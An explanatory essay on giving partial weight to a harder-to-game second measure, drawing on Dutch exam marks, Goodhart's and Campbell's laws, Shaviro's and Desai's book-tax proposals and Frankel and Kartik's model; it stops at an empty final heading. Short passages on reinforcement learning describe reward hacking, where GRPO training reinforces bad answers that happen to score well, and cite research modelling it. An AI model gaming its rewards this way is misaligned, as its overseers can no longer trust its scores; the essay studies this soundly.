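# Giving partial weight to a second measure as a defence against gaming the first

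## What a partial weight is and what it can do to gaming

A partial weight is a way of scoring people, firms or AI systems on two measures so that they gain less by manipulating the easier one. Suppose a pupil gets 80 out of 100 from her teacher and 60 on an external exam. If the exam has a weight of 0.5, her final mark is 70, halfway between the two.

The teacher's mark here is the primary measure, P: the measure on which rewards first depended, and one that is easy to manipulate. The exam mark is the secondary measure, Q, which stands for roughly the same thing and is harder to manipulate. The difference Q − P is the gap (here −20), and the weight w is a number between 0 and 1. So:

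score = P + w(Q − P) = (1 − w)P + wQ

The right-hand form shows that one more point from the teacher adds 1 − w to the final mark, and one more point on the exam adds w. When only the teacher's mark counted, a ten-point favour from the teacher added ten points to the final mark. It adds five at w = 0.5 and two at w = 0.8. Ten extra points on the exam, which used to add nothing, now add five or eight. The weight therefore reduces the gain from manipulating the teacher's mark and increases the gain from manipulating the exam score. How hard anyone tries also depends on the stake, meaning what one more point of the final score is worth to whoever is being measured. If a university place depends on the result, even a fifth of a point may be worth some effort.

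Dutch secondary schools use w = 0.5. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Secondary school leaving examination*, schools set their own exams, while the national exam has the same questions for every pupil in the same type of education. The final mark in a subject is the average of the two, rounded to a whole number out of 10, according to *Final exam results* from CBS, the Dutch statistics office. Because of the rounding, the same increase in the school mark can raise one pupil's final mark and leave another's unchanged. If a school raises its mark from 6.0 to 6.5, a pupil with 5.9 on the national exam gets a 6 either way, but a pupil with 4.8 goes from a 5 to a 6.

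US tax law used the same fraction from 1987 to 1989, when the base of a minimum tax included half the gap between a company's book income (the profit it reports to investors) and its taxable income (the profit it reports to the tax authority). Here P is taxable income and Q is book income. The tax scholar Daniel Shaviro later proposed his own half-way rule.

### Gaming and real improvement

Gaming is effort or reporting that changes a measure without improving what the measure stands for. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) uses the example of a bank that computes a credit score from what it can observe about applicants. Some applicants become better able to repay, while others raise their score without changing their ability to repay. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) draws the distinction causally. In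 gaming, changing the measured feature has no effect on the outcome, whereas in improvement a person changes something further back, such as effort, that affects both the feature and the outcome. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) notes that gaming can add false positives (loans to people who will default), while improvement can add true positives.

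The score formula does not separate learning from gaming, but the two affect the score differently on average. A pupil who learns more algebra will usually get higher marks from both her teacher and the exam. If both marks rise by one point, her score rises by (1 − w) + w, which is one point whatever the weight. A favour from the teacher that raises only P by one point adds 1 − w. The simplest argument for a partial weight is that it reduces the gain from gaming one measure without reducing the gain from learning. However, drilling on the question formats that teacher and examiners share also raises both marks, so it adds the full point at every weight.

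### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to guide policy, and each tended to choose the definition of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the definitions the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, saying that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

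In a recollection that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper theory. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularities he described were genuine but depended on the institutions in force when statisticians collected the figures. Most people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version omits Goodhart's observation that officials who set a target like to be able to say they have met it, and may ignore others' manipulation of the result. A teacher who marks her own pupils can face the same temptation.

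The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from studying social programmes. He presented a version of his paper in 1974 and published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law is that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. He admits that the evidence in the paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), is mostly anecdotal, but the anecdotes are good. Contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them answers to items on the final test. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their target was set in weight and the smallest when it was set in number of nails.

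Campbell also describes a case in which the authorities switched to a measure that was harder to fake. Early US estimates of enemy casualties in Vietnam were unverifiable and far too large, so the military introduced the body count, a more conservative figure that someone could check. Commanders then used it to grade battalions, and having bodies to count became a goal for units. Campbell blames that goal for the part Lieutenant Calley played at My Lai. The count still corrupted what it measured once careers depended on it. But it fully replaced the estimates (w = 1), so the case doesn't show what half the pressure would have done.

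In the model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), people manipulate a measure more when it carries more weight. The measure a person presents equals η + mβγ, where η is the quality the rule-maker wants to know, β is the weight the rule puts on the measure, γ is how far the person tends to manipulate, and m scales the effect. If η is 60 and mγ is 20, the measure is 80 at full weight and 70 at half weight. Moving weight from P to Q therefore brings P closer to the true quality but takes Q further from it.

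Campbell assumed that several measures together would do better than one, and noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted it in 1956. According to a summary by Martin, an accounting professor, Ridgway objected that people who face several separate targets have to judge for themselves whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another, and can relieve the pressure on one by slacking on another. A composite with explicit weights removes some of that freedom, but Ridgway reported that when the US Air Force used a composite, morale fell, crews turned against each other and communication suffered. Explicit weights set how much each measure counts, but they don't reduce people's wish to score well.

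### Averaging to reduce error

People also average measures to reduce the effect of luck. Every mark is partly luck, such as a bad night's sleep or a question on the one chapter the pupil skipped. If the luck in two marks is independent, some of it cancels in the average. Gaming doesn't cancel this way, because it pushes marks in one direction. If a teacher adds ten points to one mark as a favour, the average at w = 0.5 is still five points too high.

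The weight that best reduces error can be far from the weight that best discourages gaming. Suppose a teacher's mark and an exam mark are both right on average. The teacher's mark draws on a year of work and is typically off by 5 points, while the exam takes a single afternoon and is typically off by 10. If the exam gets weight w, the variance of the combined score (the average squared error) is (1 − w)² × 25 + w² × 100. This is lowest at w = 0.2, where the typical error is about 4.5 points. At w = 0.5 the typical error is about 5.6 points, which is worse than using the teacher's mark alone. Someone worried only about luck would therefore give the exam a fifth of the weight, but someone worried about generous teachers might want to give it much more and would have to accept a noisier score.

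Noise can justify a low weight even in a model about incentives, and even if nobody cheats. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) considers a designer who sets the weights in an AI benchmark, a standard test that an AI laboratory then tries to score well on. With a single item, the best weight is the item's value to society multiplied by x/(x + rs), where x is large when effort is easy to exert and productive, s is the noise in the measurement and r is the laboratory's dislike of risk. If x and rs are equal, the item's weight is half its value to society.

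Q can also be wrong, because a measure that is harder to manipulate is not necessarily more accurate. IZA World of Labor's *The merits of teacher assessment versus external exams to measure student achievement* reports that economists have found growing evidence of bias in teachers' assessments, while educationalists and psychologists point to the harm that exam stress does and argue that teachers' marks and exam marks agree closely anyway.

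### Where gaming can go

To judge a weight's effect, one has to check four things: gaming of P, gaming of Q, gaming that raises both measures or that neither records, and real performance.

Gaming of P should fall, since each point gained on P now adds only 1 − w points to the combined score. Something like the reverse happened in the Netherlands in 2020, when the authorities cancelled the central exams and final results depended entirely on schools' own marks. NL Times' *Scrapping of final exam resulted in significantly more high school graduates* reports a newspaper survey of 350 schools in which a third saw every final-year pupil graduate, about five times as many as in the previous three years. Generous marking may have contributed, but pupils also had more time to study and more chances to resit school exams, and the survey cannot separate these causes.

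People had nothing to gain from gaming Q until it was given weight. In schools, gaming Q means coaching for the test paper, and in the Texarkana case it meant handing over the answers.

Gaming that escapes both measures is harder to see. In Portugal, Silva and Pereira found a striking discrepancy between teachers' grading in subjects with a national exam and in subjects without one, which a study confined to examined subjects would miss. Neglect of unmeasured work can also escape both measures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models work that has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, and proves under its assumptions that effort on the uncovered dimensions never exceeds the ideal level and generally falls short of it. A secondary measure helps with this neglect only if it covers something the primary measure leaves out.

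Real performance needs to be checked separately, because less gaming does not guarantee more learning, and gaming can do harm that does not show up in either mark. *Grade Inflation* links school records from Los Angeles and Maryland to later education and earnings. Pupils whose teachers had higher average grade inflation later scored lower on tests, were less likely to graduate or enrol in college, and earned less.

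Deterrence, then, is a fall in total gaming, counted over every way of gaming. Displacement is gaming that leaves one measure and reappears in another measure or in an unmeasured place. Some invented figures show how easily one passes for the other:

| | Gaming of P | Gaming of Q | Gaming of both, or unmeasured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the weight | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Deterrence only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
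| Displacement only | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Some of each | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Gaming of P halves in all three cases, so a researcher who watches P alone would report the same success each time. A shrinking gap between the two measures is no better as a sign, because the teacher's 80 and the exam's 60 can meet at 60 if the teacher stops being generous, or at 80 if someone coaches the pupil through the paper. The totals also depend on a common unit, which real data rarely have. Adding an hour of coaching to a shifted profit figure requires a judgement about how much each one matters.

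### Averages, minimums and conditions

A partial weight averages the two measures, so a gain on either one raises the score as long as w is strictly between 0 and 1. A minimum tax charges the larger of two bills, so reducing one saves nothing once the other is larger. Conditional credit counts one measure only if another has been satisfied. For example, an AI training rule in *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives extra rewards only when the answer is right.

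Actual rules combine averages with minimums. The US law of 1987 to 1989 used an average to calculate a minimum tax. Dutch pupils in the two more academic tracks, havo and vwo, get an average of school and national marks, but they must also average at least 5.5 on the national exams, according to Ouders en Onderwijs, a Dutch organisation for parents. CBS's *Stricter exam requirements* (2012) dates this separate requirement to the school year 2011/12. A pupil with an 8 from school and a 5 on the national exam in every subject has a comfortable average of 6.5 but still fails, and would fail even if her school raised its marks to 10.

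### How a reward changes an AI model

In reinforcement learning, a stage of AI training, a model produces several answers to the same question and a scoring rule gives each answer a numerical reward. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and repeats this over many questions. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method called GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the answers that earned 1 get +1 and become more likely, and the others get −1 and become less likely. A bad answer that happens to score well gets the same push as a good one, without any intention to cheat, and AI researchers call the result reward hacking. When the answers in a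 group differ only on P, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 − w, so the push toward higher P is as strong at w = 0.5 as at w = 0. The weight changes the direction of training only when the answers also differ on Q.

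## The case for going half-way when the two temptations are opposed

A pupil and a generous teacher both want the school mark and the exam mark to be high. Company managers have opposite aims for their two profit figures. They want taxable income (P) to be low, because the company pays tax on it, and book income (Q) to be high, because investors judge them by it. Daniel Shaviro argues that a partial weight can set these aims against each other.

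Shaviro (2009), in *My tax & accounting article comes out*, describes a rule that would adjust the taxable income of large, publicly traded companies 50 percent of the way toward their book income. A company with taxable income of $100 million and book income of $160 million would pay tax on $130 million. If its managers hid another $1 million from the tax authority, the taxed amount would fall by only $500,000, and adding $1 million to book income would raise it by the same amount. Shaviro calls this a "Madisonian" offset, after James Madison's hope that rival ambitions in government would keep one another in check.

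Shaviro (2020), in *What are Minimum Taxes, and Why Might One Favor or Disfavor Them?*, would define taxable income and reported profit differently if nobody manipulated either one, because a tax base divides up the tax burden and a profit report informs investors. He also allows that managers don't simply want low taxable income and high reported profit. He notes that they like to smooth reported profit from one period to the next, and that they have most reason to push it up when they care mainly about the near future.

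Part of the gap between the two figures is legitimate. For tax purposes, US companies could deduct the cost of machines faster than in their accounts, leave out earnings kept abroad, and deduct the gains employees made on stock options. In *The Divergence between Book Income and Tax Income* (2003), the finance scholar Mihir Desai estimated that these items came to about $133 billion in 1998 for companies with more than $250 million in assets, which left another $154.4 billion of the gap unexplained. He found that the pattern fitted a rise in tax sheltering and that inflated profit reports could not fully account for it, though he inferred the sheltering from the figures and did not observe it. Shaviro would take some of the legitimate items out of the gap before applying the weight, so that a company doesn't pay more tax just for owning a lot of machines.

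### A model of the two temptations

A small model, offered as an illustration, shows how the weight affects each temptation. Let t be the tax rate, and let m be the outside gain from one more dollar of reported profit, for example through the share price or a manager's bonus. Hiding a dollar of taxable income lowers the taxed amount by 1 − w and saves t(1 − w). Inventing a dollar of book income brings in m but adds tw to the tax bill, so the net gain is m − tw. Suppose managers manipulate each figure in proportion to what a dollar of manipulation gains them. With a tax rate of 20 percent (t = 0.2), the gains are:

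| Weight | Hiding a dollar of taxable income | Inventing a dollar of profit, m = 0.15 | Inventing a dollar of profit, m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 cents | 15 cents | 5 cents |
| 0.25 | 15 cents | 10 cents | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 cents | 5 cents | −5 cents |
| 0.75 | 5 cents | 0 | −10 cents |
| 1 | 0 | −5 cents | −15 cents |

At m = 0.15, a weight of 0.5 halves sheltering and cuts profit inflation by two thirds. With the school marks, the two kinds of gaming cannot both fall, because any weight on the exam gives someone a new reason to coach for it.

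At m = 0.05, the same weight still halves sheltering, but managers now lose 5 cents for each dollar of profit they invent and gain 5 cents for each dollar they conceal. They therefore understate profit by as much as they used to overstate it, and investors are no better informed than before.

The switch from overstating to understating comes where w = m/t. A half weight therefore leads to understating whenever m is below 10 cents at a tax rate of 20 percent, or below 17.5 cents at the 35 percent rate in force when Shaviro made his proposal. In the general formula, the best weight also depends on how quickly manipulation becomes harder. But Shaviro's argument already depends on investors rewarding reported profit quite strongly.

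### Tax shelters that also inflate profit

Desai (2007), in *Testimony of Mihir A. Desai*, asked US senators to imagine a household that could report one income to the tax authority and another to its mortgage lender. The household would soon find reasons to count something as an expense for the tax authority but not for the lender. In practice the lender can look at the tax return, so understating income to save tax makes it harder to borrow, and overstating income to borrow more raises the tax bill. Companies don't face this trade-off because they keep two sets of figures.

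His examples suggest that managers often use one transaction both to cut taxes and to raise reported profit. The energy company Dynegy considered a tax shelter but dropped it after a journalist wrote about such deals. It returned to the idea when investors began to doubt the quality of its earnings. Managers then sized the deal to add $300 million to operating cash flow and 12 percent to net income. Enron's earlier shelters had already ensured that it would pay no tax for years, but it added another, Project Steele, to create $133 million of book income before tax. The fees were more than $11 million. According to internal documents, the bank that sold the deal expected little interest in its tax benefits alone, but thought clients would pay a substantial fee for a version that also increased reported profit.

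Desai and Dharmapala (2009), in *Earnings Management, Corporate Tax Shelters, and Book-Tax Alignment*, also examine a real tax shelter. They conclude that bringing the two figures closer together may help both investors and tax authorities.

The model gives some support to this. At t = 0.2 and m = 0.15, a transaction that hides a dollar of taxable income and also adds a dollar to book income gains 35 cents with no weight and 15 cents with a weight of 0.5. That 20-cent reduction is twice the reduction for a plain shelter. In Enron's case, the weight would have added half of Project Steele's $133 million to taxable income, but deductions left over from the earlier shelters might have absorbed it, leaving no extra tax to pay.

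Dynegy and Enron are also companies that investigators caught, as Desai acknowledges, and other firms may behave differently. He cites a 2004 study by Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew of firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, found to have fraudulently overstated their earnings. These firms had paid significant tax on the profits they made up, which Desai reads as a sign that they feared the tax authority more than their investors. But the finding counts somewhat against the half weight, because an invented dollar that a company reports in both sets of figures is taxed in full at any weight. The rule would have added nothing to these firms' tax bills, and they evidently thought the exaggeration was worth the tax.

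Desai's proposal goes further than Shaviro's. He wants to tax book income by default, at a lower rate, with exceptions that Congress chooses for particular policies. He rejects the idea that tax and investor reporting have always needed separate measures. When the corporate income tax began, economists, accountants and companies argued for taxing accounting profit, and companies complained that a second definition would duplicate the cost of their accounting departments.

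Accounting scholars mostly disagree. Hanlon and Shevlin reviewed the evidence and concluded that making the two incomes conform was unlikely to reduce sheltering and would deprive investors of information. UNC Tax Center's *Financial Accounting Income Should Not Be Included as Part of the Tax* also objects to the loss of information, and warns of politicised accounting standards. Desai replies that the international evidence covers only a handful of countries, and that those with a single measure also tend to have concentrated share ownership and rely on bank finance, either of which could explain uninformative accounts. Shaviro suspects accounting scholars of some "not in my backyard" thinking, because they see the damage to accounts more clearly than the damage to tax. But he takes their evidence seriously, and wrote in 2020 that the research on how firms responded to the 1987 rule leans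 against penalising the gap at all.

### Half the gap or a minimum tax

A government that wants to use book income can add half the gap between book and taxable income to taxable income, or it can set a minimum tax on book income. Shaviro compares the two rules for a company with taxable income of $1 billion, book income of $1.5 billion and a regular tax rate of 20 percent. The regular tax is $200 million. Under the first rule, the company pays 20 percent of $1.25 billion, or $250 million, which is $50 million extra. A minimum tax of 10 percent of book income would be $150 million, which is less than the regular tax, so the company would owe nothing extra.

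Shaviro also writes that the two rules produce the same overall bill once book income is at least double taxable income, but this is a slip. If book income were $3 billion, the company would pay $400 million under the half-gap rule and $300 million under the minimum tax. The bills match only when taxable income is zero. Above the doubling point, what the two rules share is the tax on one more dollar of book income:

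| | Half-gap rule | Minimum tax, book income under twice taxable income | Minimum tax, book income over twice taxable income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax saved by hiding a dollar of taxable income | 10 cents | 20 cents | 0 |
| Tax on one more dollar of book income | 10 cents | 0 | 10 cents |

Under the minimum tax, the company in Shaviro's example could shelter another $250 million and save the full 20 cents on each dollar, or $50 million in all. Its regular tax would then be $150 million, and further sheltering would save nothing. Under the half-gap rule, sheltering the same $250 million would save $25 million.

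So a minimum tax stops sheltering completely in some companies and has no effect on it in others. Shaviro calls the two groups clienteles and expects them to trade with each other. A company that already pays the minimum gets no benefit from an extra deduction, so it has a reason to let a company on the regular tax own the asset that produces the deduction. He also expects managers to waste effort on keeping the two tax bills equal. But he sees one advantage in the division, which is that companies on the regular tax have no new reason to make their accounts less informative.

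A separate tax on book income has a different weakness. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a 7 percent tax on book profits above $100 million, on top of the regular tax. It would have reduced the gain from inventing a dollar of profit by 7 cents, but hiding a dollar of taxable income would have saved as much tax as before. It would also have taken 7 cents from every dollar of honestly reported profit above the threshold. Under the half-gap rule, a dollar honestly reported in both figures bears only the regular tax. Shaviro prefers to target the gap partly for this reason, since real profits are good for shareholders and the government has no reason to discourage them.

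The half-gap rule avoids creating clienteles only if it can lower taxable income as well as raise it, and the 1987 law could only raise it. Suppose a company earns $100 million in each of two years, apart from a single loss of $40 million that it records in its accounts in the first year and deducts for tax in the second. Book income is $60 million and then $100 million, and taxable income is $100 million and then $60 million. A two-way rule taxes $80 million of income each year, which adds up to the $160 million the company earned. A rule that can only raise taxable income taxes $100 million and then $80 million, which is $20 million too much.

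When Congress returned to book income in 2022, it chose a minimum tax. Brookings' *The corporate AMT* describes the law as a response to concern about profitable companies that paid little or nothing, including 55 large corporations that one report said had paid no federal income tax in 2020. The tax generally applies to companies whose adjusted book income has averaged $1 billion a year (Shaviro 2022, *Ten thoughts about the new book minimum tax*). A company with no taxable income would owe the same amount under a 10 percent minimum as under a half-gap rule at a 20 percent rate. A legislator worried mainly about headlines would therefore gain little from the half-gap rule, because its advantage is in how it treats companies that shelter some of their income and still pay regular tax.

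### Penalties, definitions and Congress

After presenting his proposal at a New York University colloquium in 2008, Shaviro answered the most common objections. One was that the government could simply raise penalties and audit more. Shaviro agrees that this might be a good idea and that, if it worked, it would weaken the case for his rule. But managers also spend money on legal transactions whose only purpose is to change the figures. One example he gives is a financial instrument that counts as debt for tax but not in the accounts. If a company can deduct a $10 million payment on it from taxable income without reducing book income, it saves $2 million at a 20 percent rate. Giving book income half the weight cuts that saving to $1 million, without an auditor having to find anything wrong with the deal.

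Critics also asked why Congress shouldn't write better definitions of income. Shaviro supports that too, but he thinks any workable definition will leave room for judgement, which managers will use to lower one figure and raise the other. A test of whether a transaction has real economic substance can be stricter or looser, but even the best version will let through some shelters with just enough substance to pass. He slightly overstates the case when he claims that only a link between the two measures can deal with this, because auditors can challenge self-serving interpretations as well as false entries. Still, giving the second measure partial weight reduces what managers gain from the interpretations that auditors don't overturn.

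It is harder to explain why going half-way is wise if going all the way would be a mistake, as Shaviro accepts it would be. Countries such as Germany have moved away from using one set of books for both tax and financial reporting, and he doesn't want the United States to adopt one. His reason concerns Congress more than managers. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which works under the SEC and draws its staff from the accounting industry, writes the US rules for measuring book income. Interest groups lobby it, but Congress has interfered relatively little. If book income became the tax base, a legislator who wanted to cut an industry's taxes would have a reason to change how that industry reports profit to its investors.

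The model's arithmetic also applies to legislators. At a 20 percent rate, a rule change that removes a dollar from an industry's book income saves it 20 cents under a single set of books, 10 cents under a half weight and nothing under separate books. A special deduction that lowers only taxable income by a dollar saves it nothing, 10 cents and 20 cents respectively. The two favours are therefore worth the same at a weight of 0.5, and below that the deduction is worth more. Someone worried mostly about Congress would choose a weight below 0.5. Shaviro's reply gives a good reason to keep the weight below 1 but no particular reason to set it at 0.5, and he called the proposal tentative.

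He also intends the rule to influence managers, and doesn't claim that it would restrain politicians. It is meant to give Congress as little reason as possible to interfere with the accounts, and he says the case for it would be weaker if Congress interfered anyway. He fears, and repeated in 2020, that legislators might harm book income more than the rule improves taxable income. Desai worries about the same pressure but thinks exceptions would relieve it, because Congress could grant a tax break openly in tax law. Desai adds that a move to international accounting standards might make the definitions harder for legislators to change.

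### Companies that lose little by reporting less

In *GAAP Tax*, Calvin Johnson, a law professor at the University of Texas, attacks the assumption that managers want high book income. (GAAP stands for generally accepted accounting principles, the US rules for book income.) He calls the 1987 to 1989 rule a "bragging tax" because a 20 percent tax on half of a company's extra reported profit is a 10 percent charge for boasting to shareholders. He is arguing against a tax on all book income, but his reasons also apply to a tax on half of it. In the model's terms, he thinks m is often close to zero, sometimes negative, and likely to shrink once the government taxes reported profit.

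m is close to zero in closely held companies, whose shares don't trade on a public market. Their owners and lenders can learn privately how the business is doing, so the published profit hardly matters. With m at zero and a weight of one half, every dollar of profit such a company leaves out of its accounts saves it 10 cents. Shaviro avoids much of this problem by limiting his rule to publicly traded companies. The 1987 law also covered other companies, using statements they had given to lenders or investors.

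Even public companies sometimes want to report less. After a takeover of the Thor Power Tool Company, new managers wrote down a large amount of inventory, apparently to put the costs on their predecessors' record and make later years look better. A company that already expects a bad year may take a "big bath" and move future losses into it, because investors forget one terrible year sooner than a string of poor ones. Others hold income back so that profits seem to grow steadily. If concealing a dollar this year gains managers 5 cents with investors, m is −0.05. A half weight then raises the total gain to 15 cents, because the tax adds to an incentive managers already had.

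Johnson's broadest objection is that reported profit only serves to inform investors, and managers can inform them in other ways. If the government taxes reported profit, he expects managers to report less and explain the company's real condition in footnotes, or to give data to rating firms that would publish their own index. Either alternative would make a dollar of reported profit less valuable, so the tax itself would lower m.

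Recent evidence makes this plausible. *The Role of Non-GAAP Reporting in Conforming Tax Avoidance* covers 2,904 companies from 2003 to 2019. Those that published their own adjusted earnings alongside the official figure engaged in more tax avoidance that also lowers official profit, and saved an estimated $9.6 million a year in tax. For example, the food company Seneca adopted an inventory method that reduces both official profit and tax, and has since told investors every year what it would have earned under the old method. The link between publishing adjusted earnings and this kind of tax avoidance was 55 to 85 percent weaker among companies for which lower official profit or adjusted earnings were more likely to have other drawbacks, such as lower pay for managers. The data end before the 2022 tax, so they are better evidence of the size of m than of how firms respond to a weight.

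The weight doesn't reduce the gain from this kind of avoidance, just as it doesn't reduce the gain from drilling that raises both of a pupil's marks. A company that lowers both figures by a dollar saves t and loses m, so it gains t − m at any weight. At t = 0.2 and m = 0.05, that is 15 cents. An ordinary shelter is better without the weight, when it gains 20 cents. At w = 0.5 it gains only 10 cents, so the company does better to lower both figures.

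Johnson also points to 1954, when Congress brought tax accounting closer to business accounting by letting companies set up reserves for future expenses and postpone tax on income received in advance. Companies did both immediately, and a year later Congress repealed the provisions retroactively because of the lost revenue. The episode shows how quickly firms respond, but it is weak evidence against Shaviro's rule, because the 1954 provisions cut companies' tax when they followed accounting practice, whereas Shaviro's rule taxes them more when they report high profit.

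Johnson would replace book income with the change in a company's share price plus dividends, averaged over about three years to smooth out market swings. Managers can tell shareholders about earnings in a footnote instead of the earnings report, but they can't easily push down the share price without hurting shareholders. In the model, m would then be close to a full dollar, far above any likely tax rate, so understatement would not be profitable even at a weight of 1. However, closely held companies, which have the least to lose from reporting low profits, have no quoted share price.

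## The case for a middle weight when manipulation gets steadily costlier

Shaviro's argument depends on managers wanting one figure low and the other high. A middle weight can still reduce gaming when people want both figures high, as with school marks, provided that each extra point gained by manipulation is harder or riskier to get than the last. This is often plausible. A teacher who rounds a 79 up to an 80 risks almost nothing, but if she turns a 60 into an 80, a colleague may ask to see the essays. Coaching also has diminishing returns, since the first hour shows the pupil how the exam paper is laid out and the tenth adds much less.

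### Deriving the best weight

Suppose that inflating a measure by g points costs cg²/2. With c = 1, one point costs 0.5, two points cost 2 and three cost 4.5. The coefficient c is c_P for the teacher's mark and c_Q for the exam, and s is the stake.

Inflating P by g points brings in s(1 − w)g. It pays to continue until the next point costs as much as it brings in, which happens when c_P × g = s(1 − w). So people inflate P by s(1 − w)/c_P points and, by the same reasoning, Q by sw/c_Q points. Each of these counts in the final score only in proportion to its weight, so the final score is too high by

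(1 − w) × s(1 − w)/c_P + w × sw/c_Q = s[(1 − w)²/c_P + w²/c_Q].

The squares do the work here. If a measure loses half its weight, people inflate it half as much, and each inflated point counts half as much, so its contribution falls to a quarter. The sum is smallest at

w = c_Q/(c_P + c_Q).

Suppose the exam is four times as costly to game as the teacher's mark (c_P = 1, c_Q = 4) and the stake is 1. The best weight is then 0.8:

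| Weight on the exam | Points gamed on P | Points gamed on Q | Sum of the two | Inflation of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The score gets more accurate when the school gives some weight back to the teacher's mark, even though that mark is easier to game, because a small weight gives people little reason to game it. At w = 0.95 they inflate the teacher's mark by 0.05 points, which adds only 0.0025 to the score because the mark makes up a twentieth of it. The amount added by inflating the exam result falls to about 0.226, from 0.25 when the exam has all the weight.

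The stake doesn't affect the best weight. Doubling it doubles the inflation at every weight, and 0.8 remains the best choice.

The "sum" column supports a middle weight less well. If a gamed point counts equally wherever it occurs, total gaming keeps falling until w = 1, so the exam alone is best. A weight of 0.8 is best if we count the damage to the final score instead. It is also best if we count the effort people waste on gaming, because at any given stake that effort is proportional to the inflation of the final score (half as large at a stake of 1). On all three counts, any weight above zero is better than none, even though people now game the exam as well. This depends on the exam being harder to game. If both measures were equally hard to game, the sum would stay at 1 whatever the weight, because gaming would only move from one to the other, although a half weight would still halve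 the inflation of the final score.

The exam may also be a poorer guide to what the school cares about, for example because it leaves out laboratory work. Suppose the harm from this adds 0.25w² to the total. The school then wants to minimise (1 − w)² + 0.25w² + 0.25w², and the best weight falls from 0.8 to two thirds.

With this penalty the stake does matter, because a higher stake increases inflation but not the harm from a poor fit. The best weight becomes s/(1.25s + 0.25), which is 0.4 at a stake of 0.2, two thirds at a stake of 1 and 0.78 at a stake of 10. A class prize should therefore depend more on the teacher's mark than a university place does. The 0.25 is a judgement about how much inflation is as bad as a given amount of poor fit, and data on gaming can't settle it.

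### Why a measure becomes less informative as decisions depend on it

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik trace the harm from manipulation to differences between people. If every pupil's score were 0.2 points too high, the school could subtract 0.2 and no harm would follow. But some pupils have better access to test preparation, and some website owners are better than others at pushing their sites up the search results. A high figure can therefore indicate quality, skill at manipulation or both.

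In the formula η + mβγ, a person's measure is true quality, η, plus manipulation, mβγ, which grows with the person's gaming skill γ and with the weight β. The decision-maker gives each person an allocation, such as a loan or a search ranking, and wants it to be as close as possible to true quality. The allocation equals β times the measure, plus a constant. The weight β resembles 1 − w, but lowering it shifts weight to the constant rather than to a second measure. When β = 0, everyone gets the same allocation.

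As an example, suppose m = 1 and a college tests applicants whose ability and gaming skill vary equally and independently. The college first looks at scores from a year when nobody had a reason to prepare. Each extra point on the test goes with one more point of ability, so the college sets β = 1. Applicants respond by preparing, some much more effectively than others. Half the variation in scores now comes from preparation, so each extra point predicts only half a point of ability.

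The college cuts β to 0.5. Applicants prepare less, the scores become more informative, and each extra point now predicts 0.8 more points of ability. If the college then raises β to 0.8 to match, that figure drops to 0.61. As the college keeps adjusting, the changes get smaller and β settles at about 0.68, where the weight on the score equals the ability that an extra point predicts. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point.

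They prove that a college that wants accurate decisions should set β below the fixed point. In this example the best β is about 0.59, which gives an average squared error of 0.289, compared with 0.318 at the fixed point and 1 if the college ignored the test.

The error has two parts. Missing information is the part of ability that can't be inferred from the scores, however well the college reads them. Misreading is the error from using a weight that the scores don't justify. At the fixed point, a weight of 0.68, there is no misreading, and missing information accounts for the whole error of 0.318. At 0.59, applicants prepare less and missing information falls to 0.258, while misreading adds only 0.031. Misreading is at its minimum at the fixed point, so lowering the weight slightly adds very little of it, but starts to reduce missing information immediately.

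The college would find it hard to keep β at 0.59 once applicants have taken the test, because its data would show that one more point on the test predicts 0.74 points of ability. Nobody can manipulate the scores by then, so the college could choose better students that year by using 0.74. But if next year's applicants expect that, they will prepare more, and the college will move back towards 0.68. Every year, it has to give the scores less weight than its own analysts recommend if it wants to keep the benefit.

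Competition makes this harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data will lose good borrowers to banks that use it fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a market with many banks or colleges to end up at the fixed point. They see more hope for organisations large enough that people manipulate specifically for them, such as Google with its search rankings, or for a government that can impose a rule on everyone. In slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, they add that more complicated rules can usually do better than a fixed weight, but a simple rule is easier for others to verify and so easier to commit to.

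When quality and gaming skill are unrelated, the adjustment is modest, since the best β is never less than about 79 percent of the fixed point. Adjusting can help much more if worse candidates are also keener to manipulate the measure, as when sellers of poor products also pay for fake reviews. In extreme versions of that case, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the measure, while the best committed weight leaves almost no error.

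The advice can also reverse. An employer who gives someone a trial project may value the ability to push up its results, because it will be useful in the job. With m = 1, once this ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the employer wants to know, the employer should give the project more than the fixed-point weight. A school that wants pupils to study for the test has a similar reason to raise the test's weight. Frankel and Kartik's main result applies to manipulation that produces nothing of value.

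### Several measures and several taxes

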